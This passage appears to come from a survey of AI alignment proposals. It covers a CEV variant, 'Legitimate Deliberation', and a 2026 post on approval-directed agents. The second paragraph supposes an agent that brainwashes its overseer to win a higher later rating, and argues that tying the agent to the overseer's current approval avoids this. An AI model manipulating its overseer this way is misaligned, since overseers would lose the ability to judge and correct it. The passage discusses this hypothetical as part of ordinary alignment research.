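Others have since stated the goal without amplification. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) proposes a variation on CEV in which people trust an AI because its reasoning is good rather than persuasive. It looks for a standard of good reasoning that would include logical validity and consistent probabilities as special cases.

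*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects amplification as too weak to reach superintelligence but keeps the idea of a system that does only what its overseer would approve of. The approval has to be the overseer's current approval. An agent that wants a high rating later might brainwash the overseer, whereas one that judges its plans by what the overseer thinks now would reject that plan, because the overseer, not yet brainwashed, would be appalled. The post compares this to Alex, who admires an honest man called Hugh and would be ashamed to win his approval by a trick. Since no human can inspect every plan, the agent needs an internal stand-in for the overseer, which might be wrong or might not understand a plan for some new technology. Christiano had hoped amplification would solve both problems, and the post offers no replacement.
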